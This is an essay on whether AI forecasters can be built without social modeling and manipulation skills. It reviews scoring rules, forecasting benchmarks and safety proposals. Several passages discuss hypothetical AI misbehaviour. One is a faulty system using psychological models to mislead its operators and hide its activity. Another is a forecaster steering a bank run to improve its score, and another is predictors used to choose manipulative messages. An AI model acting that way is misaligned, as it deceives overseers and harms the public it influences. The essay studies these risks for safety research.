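# Building AI forecasters that lack social modeling and manipulation skills

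## Forecasting, social modeling and the ways of withholding a capability

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models, to estimate the probability of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or inflation passing some level by spring. Current systems do this about as well as strong human forecasters. Better forecasts would help governments, companies and ordinary people make decisions, and few people object to forecasting itself. But a system that forecasts well may also be good at reading people, which may in turn make it good at persuading or deceiving them. Some people who work on AI risk would therefore like AI systems to become good at forecasting early, and at reading and manipulating people later or never. This plan works only if engineers can build forecasting skill without the other skills. It is far from obvious that they can, because so many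 of the events worth forecasting are decisions people make.

### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a question that will later have a yes-or-no answer. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 7,000 such questions from the news. One was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff on February 8, 2026. Another was whether US consumer prices would be up at least 4.0 percent over the year in the March 2026 report. A third was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. For each question, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date (January 15 for the tariff question), reasoned in writing and stated a probability.

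The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters are judged on their average score over many questions.

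The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, if and only if p equals q. A scoring rule that rewards honest reporting in this way is called "proper", a definition Winkler and Murphy had by 1968, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). Simple accuracy is not proper. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, imagine an event with a true chance of 0.6, for which Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 1. Both are betting on "yes", so both are right 60 percent of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. A proper score would also penalize weather broadcasters who announce a 20 percent chance of rain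 when the data suggest 5, as some have done because people forgive a forecast of rain that doesn't come.

Calibration is a separate quality, and a forecaster can have it without insight into any particular question. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Of the 965 questions that Turtel and colleagues held out for testing, 28.5 percent resolved "yes". A forecaster who knew that figure and answered 0.285 to every question would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.204. The language model scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 after training with the Brier score as its reward. A copy trained on a logarithmic score instead had about the same Brier score but was better calibrated. Its average gap between stated and actual frequencies was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the Brier-trained model.

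In this kind of training, the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome. No person rates the answer, and the events are already over, so the model cannot influence them. The procedure therefore does not directly reward the model for convincing anybody. It also does not constrain how the model reaches its probability, so if imagining what a president wants helps with the tariff question, training will favor doing so.

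### Reading people, predicting them and moving them

A system that does world forecasting can predict a vote without being able to change it. For example, an analyst with parliament members' voting records and some district polls might give a bill a 70 percent chance of passing, and be well calibrated over a hundred similar bills, without having met any of the members or knowing how to persuade them.

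Social modeling is the representation of what people believe, want and will do, and it comes in more than one form. Theory of mind is the ability to infer a particular person's beliefs and intentions, for instance that a member who praises the bill in public privately hopes it will fail. Opponent modeling adds a second mind that is doing the same. The bill's sponsor, choosing when to call the vote, must guess what the opposition leader will do, while the leader is guessing at the sponsor's timing. (Computer scientists often use the term more loosely. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, it covers the building of any model of another agent.)

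*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behavior. Showing an undecided legislator how much a bill would save their district is fair persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is a special case of it. Falsely telling the legislator that five colleagues have already switched sides would be deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation slightly differently, as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. An advertisement that everyone recognizes as a play on fear would be manipulation under the first definition but not the second, because it bypasses reasoning but hides nothing.

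A model can have one of these abilities without the others, even in a very simple game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests language models in repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents. In each of 50 rounds, both sides pick one of two actions; the seeker wins if the choices match and the hider wins if they differ. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew exactly what each one "believed" and how likely it was to make each move. They could therefore separately measure how well a model plays, how well it predicts the next move, and how well it tracks the opponent's belief. After training on examples of good moves, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher as both seeker and hider against the opponent it had trained on. Yet on six recorded games, its predictions of that opponent's next move had a squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052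 for always answering 50 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 was much better at using the opponent's belief than at inferring it. It chose the best move 67 percent of the time from the game history alone and 96 percent of the time when given the opponent's true belief.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to build a forecaster without social skills, since it shows that success with people need not depend on a single indivisible ability. It also makes social skills harder to measure, because a model that is bad at reporting beliefs may still play well against the opponent.

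### Advancing the safer capability first

Developing forecasting before persuasion is an instance of differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that even where nobody can stop a technology, people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and should try to get the protective ones first. *Differential technology development* (2022) generalizes from the familiar case of clean energy to other risky fields, and advises delaying technologies that raise a risk and bringing forward those that lower it.

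Lukas Finnveden applied this to AI and knowledge in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI. "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions find out what is true. Finnveden expects AI to do much of the work of discovering facts, making forecasts and passing them on. He thinks that if an AI takeover or human extinction happens, the most likely reason is that powerful people misjudged the danger, since nearly all of them would rather avoid both. He estimates that takeover would be less than half as likely if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He adds that a bad start could be hard to correct, because people with poor tools for judging evidence would struggle to notice which tools are better.

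He then names three balances he would like to change. AI should be good at persuading people of true things relative to its skill at persuading people of anything. It should be more useful for understanding and predicting the world than for building new technologies, though he holds this view less firmly. And developers should be able to use whatever knowledge an AI system could use for its own ends. He illustrates the last point with an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop powerful methods and hypotheses about the world while its developers see only a list of projected prices.

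Finnveden argues that understanding and building advance at different speeds because building technology usually offers quicker feedback, cleaner mathematics, narrower specialties and less politics. These reasons are plausible, but they do not help much with separating forecasting from social skill. He puts forecasting and geopolitical strategy together under "understanding", and geopolitical strategy requires modeling other governments. Building a forecaster without social modeling would mean dividing that category into two parts, where the feedback, messiness and politics are much the same in both. On persuasion, he wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims relative to false ones, which is compatible with an AI that is very persuasive. Some safety researchers go further and would keep models of humans out of AI systems as far as possible. Finnveden also expects much of this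 work to become outdated quickly, as greater computing power overtakes hand-built improvements and companies invest heavily in general ability.

Forethought's later *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists forecasting tools among the applications to speed up, and argues that when AI is moving fast, even a short lead could put a protective capability in place before the danger it addresses. The *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explain why Forethought prefers speeding up good things to slowing down bad ones. A single group can build a useful tool, but slowing something down takes wide agreement, and someone else tends to fill the gap. The appendices concede that work on an application may also advance AI in general, and count that as a drawback.

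Another argument is that forecasting is unusually safe to advance. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, so automated research can improve them without drifting far from the truth. Training an AI to do conceptual work that people find helpful could easily make it persuasive instead. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* counts automated propaganda among the main dangers and holds that the order in which people build the tools could decide whether public understanding gets much better or much worse.

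The tools Forethought has in mind, however, involve a lot of social modeling. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a scenario planner that plays out the main actors' decisions as in a role-playing game, and an intelligence tool that lists the likely incentives behind a public figure's statement. Forethought calls such tools "double-edged swords" and worries that whoever can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmaneuver or manipulate everyone else. It proposes spreading the tools widely. A developer could instead try to withhold the social skills, at any of four points.

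### Four ways to withhold a skill

- Restrict the training questions. The developer trains the forecaster only on physical, scientific or aggregate questions. The consumer-price question above would stay and the tariff question, which turns on the choices of one administration, would go. The Portuguese runoff is a borderline case, a total over millions of voters that is also about a named man.
- Filter the training data. Before the model learns anything, the developer takes out text that teaches persuasion, deception or the close reading of other people's motives.
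- Remove the skill afterwards. The developer takes a finished model and alters it until it does badly on a "forget set" of social tasks, while checking that it still does well on a "retain set" that includes forecasting.
- Restrict what the system may output. It might return a bare probability, say, and only for questions on an approved list.

Restricting the training questions may accomplish the least by itself, though it sounds the most natural. Forecasters are generally built from general-purpose language models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Turtel and colleagues, for example, started from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and trained only a small add-on to its weights. A narrower set of questions would keep such training from adding social skill, but it would not remove the skill the model already had.

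An output restriction does not change the model. The system lacks the skill only while the restriction holds, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the skill as well. The restriction also has a drawback, because people want reasons for a forecast. Yang and colleagues had every model in their benchmark write a short rationale beside its probability, though only the probability was scored, and Forethought's sketch of a forecasting tool includes an explanation fitted to the user. Such explanations are useful to decision-makers, but they also give the model an obvious way to persuade them.

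Withholding a skill in any of these ways differs from the more common practice of training a model not to use a skill it has. In nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive. They measured its propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative cues, and its efficacy, meaning how far people changed their beliefs or actions compared with others who had only read information cards. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so training a model to manipulate less often may not make it less able to influence people. To find out whether the skill is missing, testers have to try hard to elicit it, with direct instructions and probably some further training, and see whether it returns.

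### Separability as a matter of degree

Forecasting and social skill are unlikely to separate completely or not at all. Any of the four measures will probably reduce both, so evaluations need to track how much forecasting ability the model keeps and how much social skill it loses.

Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.165, where lower is better, and would score 0.204 if it always gave the base rate. After the developer withholds the social skills, it scores 0.173 on the same questions, keeping about four-fifths of its advantage over the base rate. On a two-choice test of theory of mind, where guessing gets 50 percent, it drops from 90 percent to 60, losing three-quarters of its skill above chance. Those would be good results for a developer trying to remove social skills while keeping forecasting ability. If both abilities fell by three-quarters, the developer would have merely damaged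 the model.

The comparison has to use the same questions throughout, because difficulty varies so much. Yang and colleagues found that forecasts generally improve as an event gets closer and news comes in, whatever the forecaster's skill. Calibration alone would also mislead. A model that no longer understood ministers could fall back on base rates when asked about them and stay perfectly calibrated, and only its Brier score would get worse. The forecasting score also needs to be split by kind of question, because in an overall average, good results on rainfall and commodity prices could hide a collapse on political questions.

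## Theoretical arguments about predicting people and manipulating them

A forecaster that knew nothing about people could not plan around their reactions, which is a good reason to want one. The best-known argument for building AI this way is *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but much of their reasoning also applies to forecasters. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system has learned about what people approve of and, more broadly, how people think and behave.

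### The case for avoiding human models

Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry is about checking a system's work. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. If the system knows only about transit, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people find convincing, its designs may look good partly for that reason. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who study past exams instead of the subject, which makes high marks an increasingly poor measure of what they have learned. They want audits to be independent of what the system knows, which is harder to achieve when the system knows about people, because the auditors are people.

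Leaving out human models would not completely solve the problem. If engineers repeatedly reject designs that look bad and rework the system, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not during every search for a design.

The worry is smaller for forecasters because their probabilities can be checked against outcomes. Once enough questions have resolved, a forecaster can't use knowledge of psychology to make bad probabilities look good. But people have to judge the written reasons that accompany a forecast, and they often have to act on long-range forecasts years before the outcome is known. In both cases, a forecaster that knows what people find convincing is harder to check.

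The other main argument concerns bugs. Any first attempt at a powerful system may differ from its design, and Kumar and Garrabrant would like all the nearby designs to be safe too. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, the result is probably less terrible when the objective is about puzzles than when it is about human preferences. A system that holds human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. And a faulty system with a good psychological model could work out what its operators would overlook, and so hide its activity or mislead them. Kumar and Garrabrant put this last point in spatial terms: human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small change could turn one into the other. (They add that detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer, and might contain agent-like parts with their own aims, though they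 think human modeling adds little to the second risk.)

The claim about design space matters most for forecasters, but the post gives no way to measure the distance.

### The difficulties, and Shah's reply

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal would be hard to carry out. If a system could prove theorems or build things atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use those abilities well. Tasks that seem unrelated to people can also involve human concerns. Transit systems exist to serve passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reflects its designer. Systems without human models might also lose to systems with them, because people describe what they want vaguely and a machine that cannot model them will struggle to fill in the rest. Some jobs may also go best when a machine copies human thinking.

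Forecasting avoids part of this because a forecasting question already has a precise resolution rule and a score, so the system doesn't need to guess what its user would like. The leakage and the competition are still problems. Forecasting tariffs, for instance, requires predicting what the people who set them will do.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers should accept human models and learn to manage them. He argued that picking out the behavior people want from everything a machine might do takes a lot of information, and that a system with that information understands people well. Systems without it would be less useful, so avoiding human models would help only if developers could forgo the most useful systems, for example under strong global coordination.

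The two sides moved closer to agreement in a conversation between Garrabrant and Shah that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah argued that the amount of human modeling depends mainly on the task, with physics needing little and marketing a lot, and he was happy to push AI toward tasks like physics. He also came to agree that oversight can teach a system about people. Feedback on results alone may contain little information about the people giving it, but many safety plans require people to grade how the system reasons as well, and those judgments reveal how they think. Shah guessed, with a number he admitted making up, that grading reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, while adding perhaps 1 percent to a marketing system.

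Garrabrant explained "close" in a new way, in terms of how hard it is for an overseer looking inside a system to tell two kinds of thinking apart. The overseer might be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but would find it much harder to distinguish legitimate thinking about people from manipulative thinking. A ban on all human modeling is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and this was probably their main disagreement.

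Forecasters have an advantage here because developers can grade them on results alone, using the Brier score. Leaving the reasoning ungraded removes one source of information about people, although a forecaster built on a language model has plenty of others. It also gives developers less control over how the forecaster reasons. Shah's other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a sufficiently capable physics system with its own goals would have reason to learn about people and might do so quickly.

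### From predicting a response to choosing a message

How close a forecaster is to being able to manipulate people depends on what it predicts. A passive forecast estimates P(Y | x), the probability of outcome Y given situation x. Anyone who wants to influence the outcome needs P(Y | x, do(m)), the probability of Y if they send message m. The "do" notation, from the mathematics of causation, marks something a person makes happen rather than something an observer sees.

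Predicting people and manipulating them can differ widely. Suppose a charity sends its longest letters to its most loyal donors. A forecaster trained on the charity's records would correctly predict large gifts from people who receive long letters, but a long letter to a stranger might raise nothing. To manipulate people, a system must also compare many possible messages and send the one it estimates will work best.

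A short calculation shows how much a predictor contributes to such a search. A campaign has n draft messages about a bill. Their true effects on public support vary around an average, with a standard deviation of s percentage points. A predictor scores every draft, and the scores have a correlation of r with the true effects. If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a draft that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected effect r × s × z points above average. The campaign sends the top-scoring draft, so its expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is

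gain = r × s × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws).

For 100 drafts, the expected maximum is about 2.5. With r = 0.5 and s = 2 points, the campaign gains about 2.5 points of support. With r = 0, it gains nothing, however many drafts it tries. Trying more drafts is a poor substitute for a better predictor, because even 10,000 drafts raise the expected maximum only to about 3.9. With r = 0.1, the campaign would gain 0.5 points from 100 drafts and less than 0.8 from 10,000.

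Any language model can draft the messages, so the predictor does not have to write them. Persuasion researchers have already used reward models similarly, to pick the most persuasive of several replies.

Most forecasting questions do not supply such a predictor. A forecast of rainfall is the same whichever leaflet a campaign prints, so it cannot rank the leaflets, and r is zero. The same is true of a single forecast of inflation or of a national vote. A forecaster of government decisions is a harder case. To predict whether Washington will suspend a tariff, it might learn how the administration has responded to threats, flattery and offers. A user could then ask for the chance of a suspension after each of 100 possible letters from the Indian government. The answers would help only if the forecaster had learned what letters cause, and not merely which letters tend to come before good news.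 (How well current systems handle conditional questions of any kind is a separate matter.)

Some forecasting questions can directly train a model to predict how people respond to persuasion. "What share of voters will support the bill after seeing this advertisement?" has a checkable answer, and a forecaster trained on thousands of randomized message tests would be exactly what the campaign needs. Because this question is about an aggregate, a developer who hoped to keep social skills out by training only on aggregate questions would also have to exclude questions like it. Conditional questions about physical actions, such as how a dam would affect a river, are less of a problem because knowing the answers does not help anyone word a message.

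The Brier score gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by not knowing the effects of messages. If those effects have a spread of 2 percentage points, a forecaster that always predicts the average effect will typically miss the true probability by 0.02, which worsens its expected score by 0.02², or 0.0004. Training improved the score of Turtel and colleagues' model by 0.021, about fifty times as much. So for mass opinion, a developer could give up this knowledge and lose almost no accuracy. But testers could also learn almost nothing from a good forecasting score about whether a model has this knowledge. They would have to measure r separately, using messages whose effects are already known from experiments.

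Ignoring the effects of messages reduces accuracy much more where one message can sway one powerful person. If the possible letters to a president varied in effect with a spread of 20 points, ignoring those effects would worsen the forecaster's score by 0.04 on questions where it knew which letter had been sent, nearly twice the improvement from training. With r = 0.5, picking the best of 100 letters would raise the chance of the desired decision by something like 25 points. These figures are only illustrative, but knowledge of how people respond should generally help forecasting most where it is also most useful for manipulation.

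Kumar and Garrabrant's claim therefore seems right for models that accurately predict how messages affect people. Someone could turn such a model into a tool for manipulation just by running it on many drafts and choosing the one with the best predicted effect. A system that predicts vote totals from polls would need much more modification to be used this way.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

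A forecast can also influence people simply because they read it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions that affect their own targets "performative". Such a forecast can make itself true (self-fulfilling) or false (self-defeating). For example, a forecast of many Covid cases is self-defeating if it leads a government to impose social distancing and few cases follow.

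If people react to the forecast, the true probability q depends on the stated probability p, which undermines the guarantee that the Brier score rewards honesty. The forecaster can then also lower the q(1 − q) term of its expected score, which it normally can't control, by making the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Worried readers withdraw their money, so a higher published figure makes a run more likely. In their formula for readers' reactions, three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that publishing 10, 60 or 90 percent makes that figure the true probability. The expected Brier scores of these honest forecasts are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09.

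However, the AI would score better than with any of these three forecasts if it announced that a run is certain. By the same formula, the true probability would then be 94.6 percent and the expected score 0.054. An AI that maximized its accuracy reward would announce the run and very probably cause it, even though it could have honestly said 10 percent and left the bank fairly safe.

The problem extends beyond this formula and the Brier score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, there are situations in which only one forecast is honest and another scores better. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes each, they found that the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by an average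 distance of 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the error as small as desired, but only by rewarding accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general.

These arguments apply only if the forecast reaches people who can affect the outcome, the reward depends on what happens afterwards, and training credits the forecaster for the change it caused. When a forecaster is trained on questions about past events, as in Turtel and colleagues' work, the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the forecast. Reinforcement learning on live, published forecasts could meet all three conditions.

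Developers can also train on live outcomes more safely by treating the outcome probabilities as fixed at each step and adjusting only the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind lead, under suitable conditions, to honest forecasts without favoring one honest forecast over another. Which one emerges depends on accidents such as the starting point, so the newspaper's AI could still settle on 90 percent, but it would not have been rewarded for choosing it.

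Withholding social modeling would not reliably prevent this sort of influence. A forecaster rewarded on live questions might learn, without representing depositors at all, that more extreme probabilities score better on bank runs. Social knowledge can also help avoid the harm, because a forecaster that cannot predict readers' reactions cannot warn a newspaper that printing a 90 percent forecast would cause a run.

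Another remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider a government that imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 50 percent. If many cases occur exactly when there is no distancing, no single forecast can be correct. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct, and stays correct after publication, provided the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

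Even then, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast. The government takes only one of the two actions, so a forecaster may score better by steering the government toward the action whose result is easier to predict. The remedy also requires the forecaster to predict what each action would cause. When the action is an announcement or an appeal, a manipulator needs the same kind of prediction.

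### Drawing the line at goals

Yoshua Bengio would let the system know as much about people as it can but keep it from having goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions with probabilities. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and the ability to act. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be its answers.

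Under this proposal, the system would learn to predict deceptive people and machines, much as a criminologist can understand fraud without committing it. It would train on a fixed set of data, never be rewarded for its effects on the world, and keep no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. In the bank example, the answer would be the chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing, which is useful only if the newspaper keeps it private.

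*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea mathematically. Its predictor must be able to answer questions about the effects of its own published forecasts. A separate program searches for a probability that would remain correct after people read it. If there are several, as in the bank example, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. These probabilities are messages to readers, so the search works only if the predictor can model how readers will respond. The design therefore depends on some of the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant would leave out.

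The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both the share and the factor are small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such coordination. The limit is only as reliable as these assumptions, which have yet to be tested on a full system. *Safety from Honesty* specifies that developers should not start from an existing language model, so current forecasters do not meet its requirements. The proposal is still influential. *AI Safety* (2026), for example, builds on it and describes its aim as separating prediction from "outcome-seeking agency".

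This approach stops working in the example of the campaign with 100 drafts. Suppose the campaign's staff ask a Scientist AI, which answers every question honestly and has no interest in the bill, how much each draft would raise support for it. A few lines of code then pick the draft with the highest estimate. With r = 0.5 and s = 2, the campaign gains 2.5 points, the same as with a scheming machine whose estimates are equally good, because the formula does not include the system's goals. Better training would raise r, and therefore the gain. The safety proof does not help either, because it concerns predictors that make coordinated errors, and here all the answers may be accurate.

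Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge this. The 2025 paper lists propaganda and large-scale manipulation among the possible misuses, and notes that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and doing it. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse from its argument. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail, backed up by laws and treaties: a second copy of the system would estimate the harm from each answer and block those above a threshold. This restricts the system's outputs but withholds no knowledge from it. The guardrail would also be hard to apply to the campaign, since a health department testing vaccination leaflets would ask nearly the same questions.

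Removing a predictor's goals keeps it from manipulating people for its own ends. Its users, or thieves who copy its weights, could still use it to manipulate people, so a developer who fears them has a reason to also withhold the ability to predict how messages affect people.

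## What the most accurate AI forecasters are built from

The most accurate AI forecasters today are programs built around general-purpose language models, the same kind that power chatbots. How these forecasters work affects whether developers can build a good one that knows little about influencing people.

### How accurate they are

The main evidence that AI systems now match the best human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

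Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A forecaster can do well on a dataset question by looking up how often the figure has changed by the required amount in the past. Many market questions concern one-off events, such as whether two governments will sign a particular treaty. No data series exists for these events, so the forecaster has to judge which past cases are comparable and what the people involved will do.

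In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system came first, with a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by at least as much through chance alone. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with equality than with an AI lead.

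On September 5, 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament that no AI had won before. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centers. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15 percent, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July blog post from Astral Codex Ten. Early in the tournament, the runner-up, a system from the London startup Mantic, gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, according to Inc. Russia. The average entrant gave him about 30 percent, and he won.

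The cup may not have included the best human forecasters, and it covered only about four months. In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. They normally discuss questions and update their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better. FRI uses a statistical adjustment to account for the two years since then, but it admits the adjustment is growing less reliable and planned a new human round for fall 2026. These problems are a good reason to doubt any claim that AI is ahead. They weaken the claim of rough equality less, because people and machines in the Metaculus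 Cup answered the same questions at the same time.

Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. The market score therefore mixes questions about climate, sport and politics, so it only loosely measures how well a system predicts decisions.

Another objection is that the systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench usually gives forecasters the market's probability, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters against the market price. It found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The test slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they were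 given one from ten days earlier. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard failed to beat even the older price. On ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 50, copying the older price would earn 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. These two came closest to clearly beating the market, and each does beat it if tested alone.

For separability, the copying of market prices matters more than the ranking. ForecastBench also runs simpler models, without the top entries' tools, on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price. Without it, the median was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50 percent. A market price reflects many people's judgments about what politicians and voters will do, so a system that relies on prices also relies on those people's social modeling.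 A developer could deliberately give market prices to a forecaster that understands people poorly. That would help only on questions with an active market, and decision-makers often need answers to questions that nobody is betting on.

All these ForecastBench results concern yes-or-no questions, which can hide other weaknesses. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked models to give a range of possible values for quantities that grow ever faster and may then collapse. More capable models did worse at long range, both in a strategy game and on 1,339 records of measles seasons in US states before vaccination. They were too confident that the growth would continue. But when the game forecasts were scored as yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better.

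### Inside a forecasting scaffold

In Cassi's system, for example, the scaffold first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It then retrieves current information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models each make a forecast, and another language model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability.

Such a system might split the earlier question about whether the Trump administration would suspend its tariffs on Indian imports into sub-questions, such as how long similar tariffs have lasted, whether negotiators have met, and what the president wants in return. It can run searches and check dates without understanding people. But for a question like this one, it needs some social modeling to decide which sub-questions matter, whether an official's optimistic remark is sincere, and which model's argument is strongest.

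Questions that look purely scientific can also involve social judgments. Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system used helper programs, consulted 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Most of FutureSearch's reasons were biological, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, but one was that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.

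Still, much of the accuracy may come from research rather than insight into people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage mainly to its ability to ground almost every step in historical frequencies and detailed analysis. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If this view is right, an AI forecaster with poor social skills might keep a good part of its accuracy. But this is one practitioner's impression, and Preseen's system runs on models that understand people well.

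The leading systems with public descriptions rely on general models. Mantic adapts existing frontier models rather than building its own. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, combines commercial models with some it trained itself. xAI and Google DeepMind develop frontier models. Forecasters built on such models also have the models' social skills. For example, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested the forecasting of Gemini 3 Pro, the same model that Akbulut and colleagues used in their manipulation experiments.

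The best candidate for an exception is Foresight V4, a small model that Lightning Rod can train for particular subjects and run on a single graphics processor. The company's own account, *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), reports that it performs strongly compared with much larger models and human superforecasters. Lightning Rod has also submitted it to ForecastBench. A small model probably has weaker social skills than a frontier model, but it may still have some, especially if it began as a general language model, as Turtel and colleagues' forecaster did.

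A forecaster built without a frontier model would also be less accurate, because the growth of general models has driven much of the improvement in forecasting. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold is equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models, and in November Astral Codex Ten put the lead of specialized systems at about six months. If removing social skills set a model back by six months, a scaffold could therefore help it catch up with ordinary models, but it would still be less accurate than an intact model with the same scaffold.

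### Forecasting the effects of a choice

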